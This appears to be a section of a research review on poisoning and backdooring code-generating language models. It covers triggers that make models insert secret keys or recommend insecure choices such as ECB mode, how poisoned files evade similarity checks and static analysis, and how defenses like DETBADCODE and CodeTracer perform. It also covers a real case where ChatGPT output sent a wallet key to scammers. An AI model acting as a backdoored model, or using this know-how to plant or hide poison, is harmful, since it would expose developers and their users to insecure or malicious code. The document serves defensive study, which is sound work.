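Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested six attacks on each of two models with 4 billion parameters. Two of the six made the model insert a secret key into code when the prompt contained a trigger. One defense put the known trigger into general-purpose prompts and trained the model to answer them normally. This cut the success rates of the four attacks on ordinary text to 0–1%, but the code attacks still worked 84–91.5% of the time. They may have survived because the model was retrained on a general instruction dataset rather than a collection of code. If so, clean data has to resemble the situation the attack targets, even when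 the defender knows the trigger.

Other repairs worked better on code. Kim and colleagues compared the model's internal activations with and without the trigger, then edited the weights to remove the difference. This reduced the success rate of the code attacks to 0% on both models, and general ability fell by less than 1% on average across all six attacks. But the defender must know the trigger to use this method.

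*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studied code models with natural backdoors, weaknesses that act like planted backdoors but that no attacker put there. Attack success rates stayed high after several defenses, and some defenses raised them. Unlearning, which trains a model to drop a particular behavior, reduced the average attack success rate to 1.7–3.5% on three tasks (finding defects, summarizing code and repairing it) with little loss of usefulness.

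## Screening public code before training

Both detectors, like fine-pruning, need a model that has already learned from the poison. Keeping the crafted files out of the corpus would be simpler, and Schuster and colleagues considered several basic filters for this. They collected data on two, repository size and code similarity, and gave arguments rather than data for the others.

### Size, similarity and known baits

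The attacker's 800 baited files contain about 180,000 lines of code. In a single repository they would look unusual, because only 1.5% of repositories have more or bigger files. But a rule that drops repositories with more than 180,000 lines would discard about 42% of the lines in the training corpus. In a corpus of 2,800 repositories, 1.5% is about 42 repositories, and one person could instead check whether each is a genuine project. Schuster and colleagues did not discuss such a check, and it would be far harder with millions of repositories.

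A targeted attack copies identifying text from the target, so a defender might look for training files that resemble the target's. Schuster and colleagues tried this with MOSS, a tool best known for finding copied programming assignments, on five sets of files crafted for targeted attacks on Pythia. On average, MOSS matched 42 lines between the target's files and the attacker's, and 46 between the target's files and an equal number of random files. Similarity therefore didn't reveal the attack, probably because the identifying text can be as short as a module's name in a file that is otherwise someone else's code. Five sets is a small sample, and it didn't include the files made for GPT-2, which repeat the identifying text eleven times.

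A defender who knows the bait can search for it. This would probably have exposed the ECB attack, because only about 56 of the training repositories select an AES mode, and 800 extra files choosing ECB would stand out. The difficulty is knowing what to search for. All three baits in the 2020 tests are well-known mistakes that a prepared list could have included. But Schuster and colleagues also named baits that are much harder to list, such as off-by-one errors, incomplete escaping of special characters, and memory that a program releases too early.

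A defender could also guard one repository by working out its identifying text, as the attacker does, and searching the corpus for files from other repositories that contain it. Schuster and colleagues expected this to work but did not test it. Their other figures support that expectation, since the text that identifies basicRAT appears in about 0.1% of files. In a corpus of 250,000 files, the search would return about 250 harmless files along with the attacker's. But the model's developer would have to repeat the search for every repository, company and programmer that might be a target, and many of those keep their code private. The search also would not help against an attack on all users.

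The crafted files also had some accidental features that a filter could look for, such as several near-copies of the same file. Schuster and colleagues argued that an attacker could avoid most of these filters with modest changes.

Watching the finished model for suspicious suggestions is not much better, because a clean model's suggestions can look suspicious too. Clean models are often almost 100% confident, for example when they complete `import numpy as` with `np`. They also make insecure suggestions. The clean GPT-2-based model listed SSLv3 among its first five suggestions 91% of the time.

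### Why popularity is a weak test

Developers of code-completion models have typically chosen training repositories by their GitHub stars, which any user can give to any repository. About 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 Python repositories in the archive that Schuster and colleagues used. One person can open many accounts, and some online services claim to sell stars. *Beware What You Autocomplete* used a lower threshold, drawing its corpus from Python repositories with at least 100 stars.

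In the slides for their conference talk, Schuster and colleagues pointed out that any contributor to an open-source repository could compromise the training data. They saw "no easy mitigations". They wrote that generic defenses degrade performance and that stopping a specific attack requires "domain-specific code QC" (quality control). The slides don't define this term, but for the ECB attack it might mean a rule that checks every line where a program selects an encryption mode.

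The tests support the claim about generic defenses for fine-pruning but not for the two detectors, because the team did not measure how the detectors affect accuracy. The quality control that the paper calls for has the same problem as searching for a known bait, since somebody has to write the rule before the attack.

Static analysis tools already apply large collections of such rules to code without running it, and in Improta's tests this approach beat both representation-based detectors. But an attacker can disguise insecure code, and in *Beware What You Autocomplete* the static analyzer CodeQL failed on disguised code. Asking a language model to find the poisoned files also failed, as did clustering the model's representations.

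### A filter that looks for unnatural code

In *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented a more general filter, DETBADCODE. They assumed that inserting a trigger into real code makes that code less predictable. The filter needs neither a list of baits nor a model trained on the poison.

The defender first trains a small statistical model on about 2,000 clean snippets. It estimates the probability of each token from the three tokens before it. A snippet's unnaturalness is then

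H = −Σ log P(token | three preceding tokens)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the snippet. Next, the filter deletes each token of each suspect snippet in turn and recalculates H. If H falls, the token was out of place. One odd token means little, because honest programmers also choose odd names, so the filter adds up each token's effect across the whole dataset and treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as possible triggers.

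Two further checks reduce false alarms. One rules out tokens that are about equally common under every label. The other keeps snippets where the token is an essential part of the code rather than an addition, such as the `_rb` in `get_credential_rb`. The filter deletes every other snippet that contains a suspected trigger.

Yuan and colleagues tested five kinds of inserted trigger on each of four tasks: finding defects, recognizing duplicate code, searching code and repairing code. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training data. The researchers averaged the results within each task, and the table gives the lowest and highest of the four averages.

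| Method | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 26.2–34.1% | 16.8–55.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 3.1–13.2% | 1.0–26.1% |
| DETBADCODE without the two further checks | 1.6–10.1% | 100% |

With the two checks added, the false positive rate averaged 2.0–6.5% on three of the five triggers, and recall stayed at 100%. Yuan and colleagues also retrained models on the filtered data. For code repair, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 3.8% and barely changed the quality of the repairs. Average recall was still 95–96% against triggers chosen to look more natural.

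These results are good evidence that a generic filter can be lightweight when the attacker inserts a trigger. They are much weaker evidence about the 2020 attack, whose trigger is a line that programmers write anyway. None of the four tasks is code completion, and the first of the two checks compares labels from a short list, which code completion doesn't have. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that DETBADCODE may be less effective against attacks that add no explicit trigger tokens.

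They also argue that natural triggers make weak attacks, but their evidence applies to common triggers rather than natural ones in general. When they used the word `get` as a trigger for code search, the attack mostly failed because `get` appears in 61% of the Python snippets and the model had learned to associate it with many different results. Selecting an AES mode is also a natural trigger, but it is rare, and the untargeted ECB attack that used it on GPT-2 succeeded every time.

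Like fine-pruning, DETBADCODE depends on clean code, though its source matters less. In one test, clean snippets from a different dataset still gave 100% recall. But when Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the reference code, equivalent to ten snippets in 2,000, recall fell to 0.11%.

### Tracing poison from a reported suggestion

CodeTracer, the tool introduced in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, starts from a user's report of an insecure completion, so it doesn't need to guess the bait. The report contains the user's code and the completion. A language model describes what makes the completion unsafe and identifies the unsafe snippet. CodeTracer then compares that snippet with every function in the files used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. The language model checks whether each of these files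 shows the same unsafe behavior.

The tests used CodeGen, a family of code models, fine-tuned on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. They covered eight attacks, including a version of the 2020 attack that inserted a comment as its trigger, and three kinds of insecure code, such as web requests sent without verifying the server's identity. CodeTracer missed about 3% or less of the poisoned files. Deleting the files it flagged reduced the attacks' success rates from 17–89% to 3% or less. Each trace took less than a minute and cost about $0.33.

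The screening also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, usually more than the number of poisoned ones. These false positives matter little, since 72 files are less than 0.1% of the clean data. Some may contain the same mistake, made by accident, in which case the model is better without them.

Limiting each trace to 500 files keeps false alarms low however large the corpus is. But the 2020 attack used 800 baited files per bait, so with this limit a defender would need at least two reports to find them all.

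A bigger weakness is that CodeTracer needs someone to receive the insecure suggestion, recognize it and report it honestly. A developer who doesn't know that ECB is insecure will probably accept the suggestion and report nothing. CodeTracer also assumes that the poison is in the fine-tuning data and that the original model is clean. Large models learn from much of their public code earlier, in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and CodeTracer's tests don't show whether it works on poison introduced then.

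### How much poison a large model needs

The most relevant evidence on pretraining comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the study described earlier. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough at any model size, but about 250 were enough for small and large models alike. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

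The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned two existing chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In another test, the team used poisoned text to train a model to switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that attack.

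The study used inserted triggers in all its attacks. It did not test insecure code, or whether an attack in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for attacks on code, which earlier researchers found harder to achieve than making a model produce gibberish. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many files it would take to make a current coding model recommend ECB, but it does undermine the hope that a huge corpus will dilute the poison until it is harmless.

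Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. The scale of the data reduces that advantage. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which is about 155 million documents if the clean ones were as long as the poisoned ones. A filter with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1.6%, the best average for DETBADCODE, would flag about 2.5 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. A developer might accept losing 1.6% of the data, but nobody could review that many documents by hand.

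### Cases outside the laboratory

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy cryptocurrency on the trading site pump.fun. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam address, and thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes the case and reports that scammers had spread documentation for the fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites.

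As in the 2020 attack, an ordinary request produced a harmful suggestion without any inserted trigger. But deliberate poisoning has not been confirmed in this case. ChatGPT may have learned the address from that documentation, but this is an inference, and the scammers may have been trying to fool people more than models.

To see whether the case was isolated, Chen, Saba and colleagues turned known scam pages into ordinary-looking programming requests and gave them to four models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. They then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code and tried them on seven models released in 2025, which produced malicious code 12.9% to 47.3% of the time. Those higher rates apply to requests selected because they had worked before, so they don't measure how often ordinary users receive such code.

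Chen, Saba and colleagues attribute the results to data collection that favors scale over verification. They did not inspect the developers' training data or filters, so their evidence on vetting is indirect, but it suggests that scam addresses got through whatever screening the developers did. They recommend checking the addresses in generated code against databases of known scams. Like other searches for known baits, this check misses those that are not yet listed. The models also produced scam addresses that were missing from the databases used in the study, and a major database later confirmed and added 62 of them.

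Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, is an open attempt to poison AI models. According to Futurism, it asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect the code. Its launch is not evidence that any model has been affected. Searching for a particular bait would do little to stop the campaign, because it supplies faulty code in bulk instead of promoting one insecure choice.
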